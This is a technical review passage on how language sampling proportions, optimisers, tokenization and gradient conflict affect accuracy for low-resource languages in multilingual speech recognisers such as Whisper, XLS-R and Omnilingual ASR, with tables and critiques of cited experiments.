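Training stops long before the model has finished learning every language, so the languages it learns more slowly end up with lower accuracy. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, show how long the effect of weighting can last. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early on, but most of it had disappeared after 1,000 passes over the data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave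 a theoretical explanation for networks large enough to fit all their training data. Whisper's two or three passes are probably far too few for the effect to fade.

In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, and giving the remaining examples more weight did not undo it. If the same is true of speech, a shortage of recordings is a more permanent handicap than a small share. The comparison is loose, however, and Byrd and Lipton also found that a common penalty on large parameters preserved some of the effect of weighting the examples.

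Kannan and colleagues found that sampling small languages more often got their speech recogniser to its best Kannada result sooner, but that result was no better than under natural sampling. They trained the recogniser, which received a language label for each recording, with and without the extra sampling. With it, Kannada's WER fell to a low of 21.4% about halfway through training, then rose to 24.6% as the model overfitted, learning the training recordings too specifically. Under natural sampling, the WER ended at 20.5%.

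A joint model stops training on all its languages at once, although the best stopping point differs between them. In *Language-Agnostic Multilingual Modeling*, Datta, Ramabhadran and colleagues (2020) gave four Indian languages equal weight by adding noisy copies of their recordings. The model began to overfit on Kannada, the smallest, after about 130,000 steps, while it was still improving on the other three. This helps reconcile Li and Gong's suspicion that small languages finish early with the slow learning that Kunstner and colleagues describe. A model learns a small language slowly under natural sampling, but it can finish too early on that language if developers sample it heavily.

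Language shares change where training converges when no single parameter setting is best for every language. Suppose two languages share one parameter. The common language's loss is lowest when the parameter is 0, the rare language's is lowest when it is 1, and each loss is the squared distance from that value. With shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the joint loss is lowest at 0.01, where the common language has a loss of 0.0001 and the rare one 0.98. With even shares, the joint loss is lowest at 0.5, where both languages have a loss of 0.25, and more training would not change either result.

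Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) measured such a compromise in text in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*. They trained more than 200 translation models of different sizes to near convergence, each on two language pairs. Each pair had at least 600 million training sentences, so a shortage of data could not explain the differences. In translation out of English, a language pair with share $p$ of the training examples in a model of $N$ parameters did about as well as it would have done alone in a model of $pN$ parameters. A pair with a tenth of the examples in a billion-parameter model would therefore do about as well as it would alone in a 100-million-parameter model. Results were better for translation into English, where the languages clearly helped each other. The smallest non-zero share they tried was 5%, so extending the rule to a language with 0.09% is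 risky.

Some recordings are ambiguous, which also forces a compromise that even a larger model cannot avoid. Kannan and colleagues give the example of "doctor rajkumar", a search query that could occur in several Indian languages, each with its own script. If the query sounds the same in all of them and the model has no language label, it minimises its loss by giving each script a probability equal to that language's share of such queries. It therefore nearly always chooses the most common script. About three quarters of the Bengali test utterances consisted entirely of names or English words, and without a label the model wrote 44% of these in the wrong script but otherwise correctly. Adding the label reduced the Bengali WER from 43.9% to 22.8%.

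### Opposing gradients at a stationary point

Near a stationary point, the expected gradient of the joint loss is close to zero, but the individual languages' gradients need not be. In the one-parameter example, the common language's gradient at 0.01 is 0.02 and the rare language's is −1.98. Multiplied by the languages' shares, these become 0.0198 and −0.0198, so the joint gradient is zero even though the two languages' gradients point in opposite directions (a cosine of −1).

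The same happens with any number of languages. Setting $\sum_l p_l\, g_l = 0$ and taking the inner product with $g_j$ gives

$$p_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 = -\sum_{l \neq j} p_l \langle g_j, g_l \rangle$$

If language $j$ still has a non-zero gradient, the left side is positive, so at least one other language must have a negative inner product with it. This opposition at the end of training follows mathematically from reaching a compromise. To first order, it no longer raises any language's loss, because the effects of all the languages add up to zero. It means that the model's parameters are not the best ones for every language, but it cannot show that the languages harmed each other earlier in training, or that a more even mix would have been better overall.

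Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Gradient Projection*, fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on Malay, Indonesian, Filipino, Javanese and Māori. After ordinary fine-tuning had converged, they found persistent negative cosines between gradients in a selection of these languages and four earlier ones (Thai, Vietnamese, English and French), which they took as a sign of harmful conflict. Some opposition is expected among the five training languages, because their gradients roughly cancel at convergence. The four earlier languages were not in the training mix, so their gradients did not have to cancel with the others. A negative cosine between one of them and a training language means that further fine-tuning on the training language would raise the earlier language's loss. The mean error rate on the four had already risen from 6.7% to 15.6%, so harmful conflict is a reasonable interpretation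 for them.

### Adam and other adaptive optimisers

The updates described so far move each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Most large models instead use Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of that parameter's gradient. Jean, Firat and Johnson (2019) point out in *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* that multiplying a task's gradients by a constant then has no effect if the task has its own optimiser, because the constant cancels out.

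Adam protects a rare language in parameters that no other language uses, such as those in the output layer for the letters of its own script. The language's small share reduces both the gradient and the number Adam divides it by, so the two reductions cancel. In the simple problem studied by Kunstner and colleagues, the step does not depend on the weight in the loss if the optimiser uses only the gradient's sign, as Adam approximately does. When they trained GPT-2, a small text model, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, whereas Adam improved on both rare and common words.

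Adam protects a low-resource language less when many batches contain none of its data. If the ten-hour language produced the same gradient each time it appeared, Adam's average step for a parameter that only this language uses would be roughly $\sqrt{0.21}$, or 46%, of full size. Under plain gradient descent, the average step would be a thousandth of that for a similar parameter used only by the largest language.

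Most of a recogniser's parameters are shared between languages, and for each shared parameter Adam divides the combined gradient by a single number. With shares of 0.99 and 0.01 and gradients of equal size, the common language still contributes 99 times as much to each step. It also largely determines the number that Adam divides by. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AdaTask*, demonstrated this with two artificial tasks, one of which had much larger gradients. The step size in the shared parameters was very close to what that task would have had alone, which slowed learning of the other task. In tests on images and recommendations, keeping a separate running average for each task improved results on the weaker ones.

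Muon, a newer optimiser, evens out updates across whole matrices of parameters instead of treating each parameter separately. In one test with a few large image classes and thousands of tiny ones, *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found that Muon and Adam both learned the tiny classes. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon learned rare facts faster than Adam, which kept a gap between common and rare facts. Neither experiment used speech, and a rare language, unlike a rare class, shares most of its parameters with common languages.

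### Utterance length and vocabulary

A language's weight in the loss can differ from its share of the utterances. If the software averages a decoder's loss over all the tokens in a batch, a language whose transcripts contain more tokens gets more weight. CTC loss also tends to grow with the length of the recording and transcript, and *CTC-DRO* (2025) reports that dividing by length does not fully correct this.

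The number of tokens depends partly on the vocabulary, which Whisper and many other systems build with byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes and repeatedly adds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text to the vocabulary as a new token. Sequences common in the sample become long tokens, while words from a rarely sampled language stay split into shorter ones. *BBPE16* (2026) notes that working from bytes spreads token use more evenly across languages and ensures that every character can be written, but it does not remove the bias towards frequent text.

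OpenAI rebuilt Whisper's vocabulary for its multilingual models to reduce this fragmentation, but Singh and colleagues found that Whisper still splits the German word *Geschwindigkeit* ("speed") into four tokens, even though German is one of the largest languages in the training data. With a vocabulary made for one language, the typical token became 1.9 times as long for languages in Latin script and 3.8 times as long for the others.

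Fragmentation, where the tokenizer splits a language's text into many small tokens, can increase that language's weight in training. If a language with 1% of the utterances needed 3.8 times as many tokens per utterance as the rest, it would have 3.7% of the tokens. Much of the extra weight would go to predictions of little value, such as the second byte of a letter whose first byte already narrows down the options. Longer sequences also give the decoder more chances to make errors, which can affect later tokens because each token depends on those before it.

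*Beyond WER* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) gives a Turkish example in which the correct transcript began with *Silahlar* ("weapons"), whose first token is "Sil". Whisper instead wrote "S", then "el" and "am", and ended up with the greeting *Selamun Aleykum*. Across 20 languages in Latin script, the researchers found that Whisper tended to rank the correct token lower, and to give its chosen tokens lower probabilities, when it had trained on fewer hours of the language. This pattern could come from fragmentation or simply from less training, and their comparison cannot separate the two.

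Developers can balance the vocabulary separately from the training examples. In *Massively Multilingual ASR*, Pratap, Sriram and colleagues (2020) sampled text from 51 languages to build the vocabulary and speech from the same languages to train the model, with a separate setting for each language balance. When they trained a separate model for each of their smallest languages, which had 100 to 150 hours of speech each, single characters worked better than longer tokens.

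## Measurements of gradients and weights inside models

The languages with the most recordings may shape a model's shared parameters most. Researchers have looked for signs of this in trained models by removing weights, comparing gradients and recording the decoder's predictions. Nearly all of these measurements come from models trained on only one mix of languages, so it is hard to tell what the mix caused.

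### Pruning XLS-R

Storey and colleagues tested whether XLS-R relies on what it learned from English when developers adapt it to other languages. They started from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains much smaller subnetworks that can learn a task nearly as well as the whole. They used the version of XLS-R with 300 million parameters and proceeded in three steps:

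1. They fine-tuned the model on about 12 hours of FLEURS speech in English, German, French, Spanish or Polish, for up to 100 passes over the data.
2. They pruned the encoder, setting the 70%, 80% or 90% of its weights that were closest to zero to exactly zero. The surviving weights form that language's subnetwork.
3. They trained the subnetwork for ten more passes on the same language or a different one, and measured the CER. If the language was new, they first trained for one pass with the encoder frozen.

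Removing up to 50% or 60% of the weights hardly affected accuracy, so clear differences between the subnetworks appeared only when 70% or more were removed. At 80% and 90%, the English subnetwork had the lowest mean CER when retrained on the other four languages. At 90%, its mean was 26.9 points below that of the worst subnetwork.

This comparison favours the English subnetwork, because each subnetwork's mean leaves out the language it came from. At 90% pruning, English was the hardest language to learn with another language's subnetwork, with a mean CER of 92.6%, against 47.3% for German, the next hardest. English therefore raises every mean except that of the English subnetwork. If English had been only as hard as German, the other means would have been about 11 points lower.

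Storey and colleagues also retrained the English and Spanish subnetworks on two languages that were not in XLS-R's pre-training data. Asturian is a close relative of Spanish, while Xhosa, a South African language, is unrelated to either. These are the character error rates:

| Retrained on | English subnetwork, 70% pruned | Spanish subnetwork, 70% pruned | English subnetwork, 90% pruned | Spanish subnetwork, 90% pruned |
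|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.7% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 98.0% |
| Spanish | 6.6% | 10.9% | 28.5% | 23.3% |
| Asturian | 11.5% | 17.0% | 33.3% | 33.5% |
| Xhosa | 10.6% | 20.6% | 23.1% | 21.5% |
| Mean | 10.1% | 19.2% | 29.2% | 44.1% |

The results at 70% are good evidence for an English advantage, since the English subnetwork did better on all four languages, even Spanish. At 90%, the English subnetwork's lower mean comes entirely from its result on English. Excluding English, the Spanish subnetwork averages 26.1% and the English one 28.3%.

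It is also unclear whether the English choice of weights helps. Storey and colleagues pruned the model they had fine-tuned on Spanish, but kept the weights in the positions that had been kept in the English model. At 70% pruning, this lowered the CER on English and Spanish but raised it from 17.0% to 27.4% on Asturian and from 20.6% to 23.3% on Xhosa. If the English positions were generally useful for new languages, the CER on Asturian and Xhosa should also have fallen.

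Storey and colleagues also measured the overlap between pairs of subnetworks at 90% pruning, dividing the number of weights that survive in both by the number that survive in at least one. Catalan, which made up 0.16% of the pre-training data, overlapped 80.8% with English and 78.8% with Spanish, its close relative. Asturian overlapped 84.7% with English and 81.0% with Spanish. They conclude that XLS-R builds on weights learned from English when it learns a small or new language, regardless of its language family.

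These differences are small. Because all the subnetworks are the same size, the figures mean that Catalan shares about 89% of its surviving weights with English and 88% with Spanish. But a few weights can matter a great deal. When Storey and colleagues kept the weights from both subnetworks in the Spanish model, its CER on English fell from 98.0% to 40.9%, while its CER on Spanish barely changed.

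Which language's recordings made a weight large cannot be determined from its size. Storey and colleagues also pruned XLS-R before any fine-tuning, and the resulting subnetwork overlapped more with the English subnetwork than with the Polish or Spanish one. The Catalan and Asturian subnetworks might resemble the English one simply because fine-tuning on any of the three languages changed the largest weights little.

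*PARP* (2021) describes an earlier experiment on a wav2vec 2.0 model trained only on English audio. With half the weights removed, a Russian recogniser made many more errors when the remaining weights had been chosen for Spanish, French, Italian, Kyrgyz or Dutch than when they had been chosen for Swedish, Turkish, Tatar or Taiwanese Mandarin. This grouping does not follow language families, since Kyrgyz and Tatar are both Turkic. The differences disappeared when training could restore removed weights, so a poor initial choice need not be permanent.

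Storey and colleagues go further than their evidence when they claim that XLS-R builds only on weights from the languages with the most data. English had about three times as many hours of pre-training data as each of the other four languages they pruned for, which had between 20,900 and 25,400 hours. The comparison is effectively between English and the other four, so any other peculiarity of English could also explain the result. Storey and colleagues recommend balancing the pre-training data, but they did not pre-train a model on a rebalanced mix to see whether the English advantage would shrink. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) set up that kind of experiment for text, training small language models with English making up between 90% and 20% of the data and keeping the vocabulary balanced throughout.

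### Cosines between languages during training

*Objective Soups*, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, IBM and Cornell Tech, measured gradient conflict directly. The researchers trained a speech model to transcribe English, French, German, Spanish and Catalan and to translate the last four into English. To compare two of these objectives, they trained on both for 20 passes over the data, averaged each objective's gradients over that period and calculated the cosine between the averages.

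The 20–30% of layers with conflicts were mainly the early encoder layers, which process basic features of the sound, and the same layers conflicted throughout training. Deeper layers showed no conflict. The researchers counted a layer as conflicting if even one pair of objectives was opposed, so most layers had no opposed pair. Averaging over 20 passes may hide some conflicts, though, because gradients that oppose each other at one step can agree at another.

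To test how much these conflicts matter, the researchers reweighted the objectives at each training step to find an update direction that lowers every loss. Compared with otherwise identical training, this reduced mean WER from 19.8% to 19.2% in a 150-million-parameter model and from 15.1% to 14.7% in Whisper medium. Catalan, one of the two languages whose data they repeated most often to balance the training set, improved by 0.7 points in the 150-million-parameter model and 0.1 in Whisper medium.

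Gradient conflict therefore seems to have reduced these models' accuracy only slightly. Some of the conflict was between transcription and translation, and separating those tasks helped more than separating languages. All five languages are western European and contributed equally to the batches. A language with a tiny share of the training data and no close relatives in the mix might lose more accuracy.

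### Forgetting when a model learns new languages

Adapting a trained model to new languages can create an extreme imbalance. If developers fine-tune it only on the new languages, the fine-tuning data contains none of the old ones, and nothing in the updates preserves the model's accuracy on them.

Zhang, Mouratidis and Shekhar (2026), in *Preserve to Expand*, measured how fine-tuning a speech recogniser on a new language affects its accuracy on the languages it was first trained on. The recogniser joins a speech encoder to a large language model, and only the small connector between them changes during training. They trained one connector on five Germanic languages, then fine-tuned separate copies on Norwegian, Italian and Serbian, using five hours of speech per language each time. The mean WER on the new language fell from 102.7% to 27.9%, but the mean on the original five rose from 22.6%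 to 69.7%.

Freezing the parts of the connector that were most important for the old languages, and then keeping only the largest changes to the rest, prevented nearly all of this forgetting. The final WER was 22.8% on the old languages but 35.8% on the new one. Freezing parts at random gave 29.4% on the old languages and 30.3% on the new one. Much of the forgetting therefore seems to depend more on how much of the connector changes than on which parts change.

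Ren and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting by altering the gradients. Their method, Unified Gradient Projection (UGP), keeps some recordings from the earlier languages. At each step, the software draws four utterances from each earlier language and averages their gradients into a reference gradient, $g_{\text{ref}}$, in which every language counts equally. It then checks the gradient of the current training batch, $g_{\text{cur}}$. If the inner product of the two is negative, the software removes the part of $g_{\text{cur}}$ that opposes the reference:

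$$g_{\text{final}} = g_{\text{cur}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{cur}}, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 + \epsilon}\; g_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the inner product is not negative, $g_{\text{cur}}$ stays as it is. After the projection, the gradient is at right angles to $g_{\text{ref}}$, so a small step against it leaves the earlier languages' average loss unchanged. Individual languages can still get worse. With two earlier languages, one's loss can rise by as much as the other's falls. Ren and colleagues also used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter, so the final step may not be exactly at right angles to $g_{\text{ref}}$.

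UGP combines this projection with replay, which mixes the stored recordings into the training batches. Ren and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, replay alone and A-GEM, an older projection method that computes its reference gradient from randomly drawn stored recordings. The table gives mean word error rates for the five new languages (Malay, Indonesian, Filipino, Javanese and Māori) and the four earlier ones (Thai, Vietnamese, English and French), using character error rate for Thai.

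| Method | Small: new | Small: earlier | Medium: new | Medium: earlier | Large-v3: new | Large-v3: earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 46.1% | 16.4% | 46.8% | 10.5% | 26.8% | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 20.8% | 70.8% | 18.6% | 99.8% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Replay | 22.6% | 36.1% | 17.1% | 18.8% | 12.9% | 10.8% |
| A-GEM | 23.7% | 73.6% | 15.9% | 25.5% | 22.2% | 16.4% |
| UGP | 23.3% | 28.4% | 16.5% | 21.1% | 12.9% | 6.7% |

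On large-v3, UGP prevented almost all forgetting on average and was as accurate as replay on the new languages. On the medium model, replay alone did better on the earlier languages and on the average of the two groups. Ren and colleagues write that UGP's advantage grows with model size, but the table does not show a steady trend. Compared with replay, UGP lowered the WER on the earlier languages by 7.8 points in the small model, raised it by 2.2 in the medium model and lowered it by 4.1 in large-v3.

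It is also unclear whether UGP works because its reference gradient is balanced. Ren and colleagues had two hours of stored speech for each of the four earlier languages, so even random draws would have been roughly balanced. Yet on large-v3, projection without replay had a WER of 15.8% on the new languages, compared with 22.2% for A-GEM, so something other than balance probably contributed to the difference.

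A second experiment fine-tuned Whisper small on Swahili, Persian and Arabic and measured forgetting on English, French and Russian. With ordinary fine-tuning, more new data led to more forgetting. The WER on those three languages ended 35 points above its best value with five hours of data per new language, and 112 points above it with 50 hours. Adding replay to the projection did not always help. With five hours per language, it raised the average WER over both groups from 37.9% to 43.4%.

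### What cosines taken after training can show

Ren and colleagues also compared gradients in the finished large-v3 models. The cosines between some languages' gradients were negative after ordinary fine-tuning and close to zero after UGP. Ren and colleagues suggest that UGP leads to parameters at which the languages conflict less.

When a model trained on several languages converges, the languages' gradients roughly cancel, so negative cosines between them are expected. If five languages had equal shares of the training data and equally long gradients that cancelled exactly, the average cosine between pairs of gradients would be −0.25, no matter how much the languages had helped each other earlier in training.

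A cosine near zero is also hard to interpret. Two random directions in a billion-dimensional space typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.00003, so gradients can be almost at right angles without any special training. Estimating the gradients from only a few utterances adds noise, which also pushes the cosine towards zero.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, give similar reasons for caution. They fine-tuned three speech recognisers on five Chinese dialects, with equal numbers of utterances from each dialect in every batch, and tracked the cosines between dialects during training. In successful runs, the cosines started fairly high and soon settled around zero. But at the middle of three learning rates, two of the models became persistently worse at Mandarin in such runs. Mandarin was not in the batches, so the cosines could not show this loss.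 Errors at this learning rate also spiked early in training and then fell, but the models still lost accuracy on Mandarin when Wang and colleagues changed the early updates to avoid the spike.

A better test of whether the conflict does harm is to remove it during training and measure the errors. UGP comes close to this test because it adds only the projection to replay. Its mixed results suggest that conflict causes some forgetting in large-v3 and the small model, but they provide no such evidence for the medium model.

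### How Whisper represents languages with little training data

Other researchers have studied the probabilities Whisper's decoder assigns to candidate tokens before it selects one. Liang's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition* (2026), extends Liang and colleagues' study of 20 languages written in Latin script. Whisper large-v2 transcribed about ten minutes of speech in each language. Liang then ran the decoder through its own transcripts again and recorded the 50 most likely tokens at every step. For languages with fewer training hours, the decoder spread its probability more evenly over these candidates, and the same alternatives kept recurring.

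Liang also compared languages by how often each token appeared among the ten most likely. Related languages tended to have similar profiles, even when their amounts of training data differed greatly. Finnish, with 1,066 hours, was close to Estonian, with 41. But Welsh, Basque, Lithuanian and Latvian, which each had between 21 and 73 hours, also had similar profiles, although only the last two are closely related. Liang suggests that the decoder relies on generic patterns for languages that were rare in its training data.

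This interpretation depends on groups identified in a two-dimensional plot, and Liang elsewhere describes Basque as an outlier. The vocabulary alone, rather than the decoder, could also produce such a group, because the four languages will share many tokens if Whisper splits them all into short fragments.

*The Limits of Data Scaling* (2025) also reports a follow-up with 49 languages in many scripts, in which training hours mattered much less. Liang counted the different tokens that appeared among the decoder's leading candidates during two hours of speech. The count correlated only weakly with training hours (0.18), and this correlation could easily have arisen by chance, while the writing system accounted for 63% of the variation. Liang concludes that more data alone would not remove the disadvantage of low-resource languages.

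That conclusion is too strong for this measure, because a wide range of candidates can mean either that the decoder knows many of a language's words or that it is guessing. Measures more closely related to accuracy, such as the rank of the correct token, improved with training hours in the first study. Both studies also excluded the languages that Whisper recognised worst. The first left out languages with a WER above 60%, and the second left out those with a CER above 30%, which removed 16 of the 65 candidate languages. The effect of having very little data may be largest in the excluded languages.

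The encoder's final layers may also fit under-represented languages less well. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) describes a test on seven low-resource languages that Whisper does not explicitly support. For five of them, using the output of an earlier encoder layer gave fewer errors than using that of the last layer. The researchers think later layers are more closely tied to the meaning of speech in particular languages, partly because Whisper also learned to translate.

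Training on translation may also explain some signs of English dominance. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) examines systems that connect a speech encoder to a large language model. The researchers found mostly English representations between the two, whatever language the speaker used. In systems with a Whisper encoder, these were mostly English translations or related meanings, which the researchers attribute to Whisper's training in translating speech into English. A more even mix of languages in the training data might not change this if the model still learned to translate all of them into English.

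## Experiments that change the language mix

Retraining a model on the same recordings, but with the languages sampled in different proportions, separates the effect of a language's share of the training mix from the effect of how many hours of recordings it has. A more even mix usually improves accuracy for the languages with the least data and slightly reduces it for those with the most. But few published experiments isolate the mix this way, and in one recent case the change in mix cannot explain the improvement that the developers attribute to it.

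### The sampling exponent

Most developers set the mix with a single number, the sampling exponent $\beta$. If language $l$ has $n_l$ hours of recordings out of a total of $N$, the software draws it with probability

$$p_l = \frac{(n_l/N)^{\beta}}{\sum_k (n_k/N)^{\beta}}$$

An exponent $\beta$ of 1 gives natural sampling, in which each language's share is proportional to its hours of training data, and an exponent of 0 gives uniform sampling, in which every language has the same share. Some papers state a temperature instead, which is $1/\beta$.

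The table applies the rule to the earlier example of three languages with 10,000, 1,000 and 10 hours. The last two columns show how many passes the model makes over each language's recordings, $p_l N / n_l$, in the time natural sampling takes to cover all 11,010 hours once.

| $\beta$ | Share of largest | Share of middle | Share of smallest | Passes over largest | Passes over smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
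| 1 | 90.8% | 9.1% | 0.09% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 84.5% | 15.0% | 0.48% | 0.93 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 74.2% | 23.5% | 2.3% | 0.82 | 26 |
| 0.25 | 57.5% | 32.3% | 10.2% | 0.63 | 113 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.37 | 367 |

At an exponent of 0.5, the model trains 26 times as much on the smallest language and only 18% less on the largest. The extra passes repeat the same ten hours of recordings, so they add no new speakers, subjects or words. After enough repetition, the model lowers its loss by memorising them, and its errors on other recordings of the language start to rise. Longer training makes this more likely because it multiplies every figure in the last two columns.

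Repetition can also harm pre-training, where there are no transcripts to memorise. *mHuBERT-147* (2024), which presents a speech encoder for 147 languages, first tried an exponent of 0.5, at which repeated examples took up 41% of each pass. It found that so much exposure to the same few recordings made the encoder's representations worse overall, and raised the exponent to 0.7, which cut the repeated share to 20%. The best exponent therefore depends on how little speech the smallest languages have and how long the training lasts.

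How much accuracy large languages lose also depends on the length of training. *Anuvani-LID* (2026) describes a system that identifies Indian languages from speech but does not transcribe it. After one pass through the training data, more even sampling had lowered the system's accuracy on the languages with the most data. A second pass recovered more than half of this loss, and the score for the two languages with under 500 hours rose from 0.930 to 0.970 (out of 1). Some of the apparent loss from balancing may therefore occur because the large languages have not yet had enough training steps.

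### Two early experiments

The first large tests used a different rule, which moves every language part of the way towards the size of the largest. Each language's weight is

$$w_l = n_l + \alpha\,(n_{\max} - n_l)$$

and its share is this weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Here 0 means natural sampling and 1 means uniform sampling. A quarter of the way along this scale, the ten-hour language would already have 15.9% of the examples. A quarter of the way along the other scale, at an exponent of 0.75, it would have 0.48%. The settings in the older papers are therefore much closer to uniform sampling than they look.

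Kannan and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.25$ for Google's nine Indian languages. According to their utterance counts, this raised the share of Urdu, the smallest, from 1.3% to about 7% and reduced that of Hindi, the largest, from 48% to 26%. When the recogniser received no language label, mean WER fell from 48.2% to 43.2%. Urdu's WER fell from 70.1% to 48.1%, while Hindi's rose from 18.5% to 22.3%. Marathi, the second-largest language, also got worse, and the other seven improved.

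With a language label, the extra sampling helped the other languages no more than it helped Kannada. No language's WER improved by more than 0.1 points, Urdu's rose from 17.3% to 20.4%, and the mean rose from 23.4% to 24.9%. The paper gives the first mean as 22.8%, but its nine figures average 23.4%. If the full run took about 120,000 steps, as the description suggests, the model went through the Urdu recordings nearly 80 times, compared with about 15 under natural sampling, so overfitting is not surprising.

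Kannan and colleagues think that, without a language label, the extra sampling mainly changed which language the model defaulted to for ambiguous queries, a choice the label would otherwise determine. *Anuvani-LID* offers some support for this. Its developers kept natural sampling but corrected the model's scores for how common each language was in the training data. On the main tests, this worked exactly as well as sampling with an exponent of one third. The task was only to identify the language, but a speech recogniser without a label must in effect do the same before it can write in the right script.

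Pratap and colleagues compared natural sampling, uniform sampling and a linear mix halfway between the two on 51 languages. The halfway setting worked best for the languages with the least data (100 to 150 hours) and harmed those with more data less than uniform sampling did. Pratap and colleagues believe that natural sampling was too unbalanced for the model to learn a useful shared representation, and that uniform sampling made it overfit the languages with little data.

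The second part of that explanation is doubtful. Each language had between 100 and 1,100 hours of speech, for a total of about 16,000. Under the linear rule, a language with 100 hours would have about 0.6% of the examples with natural sampling, 1.7% at the halfway point and 2.0% with uniform sampling. The halfway point worked best, and the increase from 1.7% to 2.0% seems too small to cause harmful overfitting. Pratap and colleagues also rebalanced the text used to build the vocabulary whenever they changed the speech sampling, so the vocabulary may explain some of the difference.

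### Omnilingual ASR's sampling sweep

Meta ran a much larger test while developing Omnilingual ASR. Keren and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter CTC model with seven sampling settings, for 200,000 steps each. Each setting had two exponents, one for how evenly the software drew from the corpora, such as MLS or Common Voice, and one for how evenly it drew from the languages within each corpus. The table gives mean character error rates on development recordings, with the same cut-offs as before (10 and 50 hours). The last column averages six corpora.

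| Corpus exponent | Language exponent | Low-resource | Middle | High-resource | MLS | MMS-Lab | Six corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26.40% | 8.09% | 6.75% | 3.20% | 6.09% | 16.63% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 24.38% | 7.63% | 6.60% | 3.32% | 5.82% | 15.21% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 23.79% | 8.37% | 6.50% | 3.20% | 6.55% | 14.92% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 23.42% | 8.08% | 6.54% | 3.26% | 6.32% | 14.71% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23.09% | 7.86% | 6.54% | 3.32% | 6.05% | 14.45% |
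| 0.25 | 0.5 | 23.23% | 8.70% | 6.80% | 3.25% | 7.07% | 14.52% |
| 0 | 0 | 21.14% | 6.12% | 6.28% | 3.86% | 4.47% | 14.55% |

Switching from natural to uniform sampling lowered the CER of low-resource languages from 26.4% to 21.1%, removing a fifth of their errors without any new recordings, which is among the best evidence that the mix itself matters. All 14 language groupings that Keren and colleagues examined had their lowest error rates with uniform sampling. The rate for Indo-European languages, for example, fell from 17.3% to 13.2%.

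The high-resource average also improved, because most of the 249 languages in that group are large only in comparison with the rest. A language with 60 hours makes up just 0.05% of the 120,710-hour collection, so it too gains from a more even mix. Accuracy falls for the few languages with thousands of hours. On MLS, which includes English, CER rose by a fifth, from 3.20% to 3.86%.

Repetition did not cancel out these gains, although there must have been a lot of it. If the batches were as large as those used for the released models, each run processed about 840,000 hours of audio. An equal split among nearly 1,700 languages would give each one about 500 hours, so the model would go through the data for a language with five hours about 100 times. Pre-training may have made the model less prone to overfitting than the two earlier models, which learned only from transcribed speech. Some languages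 may also have overfit without this showing in the average.

Some of the improvement may come from fewer wrong-script errors, since the CTC model received no language label. If the results from the Indian languages apply here, a model with a label would gain less from the same change in sampling. Keren and colleagues did not repeat the sweep with the decoder version of their model, which accepts a language label.

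### Languages and corpora are hard to separate

Lowering either exponent alone from 0.75 to 0.25 reduced the CER of low-resource languages by about a point, compared with more than five points for going from natural to uniform sampling. With the corpus exponent fixed at 0.5, lowering the language exponent reduced the CER from 23.79% to 23.09%. With the language exponent fixed at 0.5, lowering the corpus exponent reduced it from 24.38% to 23.23%. The paper gives one result per setting and no repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

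The 0.7 points from the language exponent understate the effect of a language's share. That exponent only evens out languages within a corpus, so it has little effect on corpora such as Meta's commissioned recordings and FLEURS, which were planned with similar hours for every language. In these corpora, a language's share depends largely on the size of the corpus. The commissioned recordings make up under 3% of the total, so when the corpus exponent gives small corpora more weight, it also raises the shares of all 348 languages in those recordings.

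When Keren and colleagues tested exponents of 0 or 1, they changed both exponents at once. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to set one exponent to 0 or 1 while holding the other fixed. The separation would still be imperfect, because many small languages occur in only one corpus. Sampling such a language more often also means training more on that corpus's speakers, microphones and topics.

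The fully uniform setting is also hard to interpret. When the corpus exponent fell from 0.75 to 0.25, the CER on MMS-Lab, the large collection of mainly religious readings, rose from 5.82% to 7.07%, as expected if more even sampling took examples away from a large corpus. An exponent of zero should take away still more, but the CER dropped to 4.47%, the lowest in the sweep. Keren and colleagues say that this setting relied too heavily on MMS-Lab.

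The software may have drawn every combination of corpus and language equally often, instead of giving each corpus an equal share as the published rule implies. MMS-Lab, with 1,143 languages, would then dominate the training, while MLS, with eight, would make up very little of it. That would fit the poor result on MLS. It would also mean that the comparison between natural and uniform sampling includes a large shift towards one kind of audio. However, the benefit was not confined to MMS-Lab, as CER on the commissioned recordings also fell, from 29.3% to 24.1%.

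For its released models, the team used intermediate settings, a corpus exponent of 0.5 and a language exponent of 0.25, which had the lowest average CER across the six corpora. Compared with uniform sampling, these settings reduced CER from 17.7% to 16.4% on Common Voice and from 27.6% to 25.4% on Babel, whose recordings are noisier. However, they raised CER by about two points for low-resource languages and 1.7 points for the middle group.

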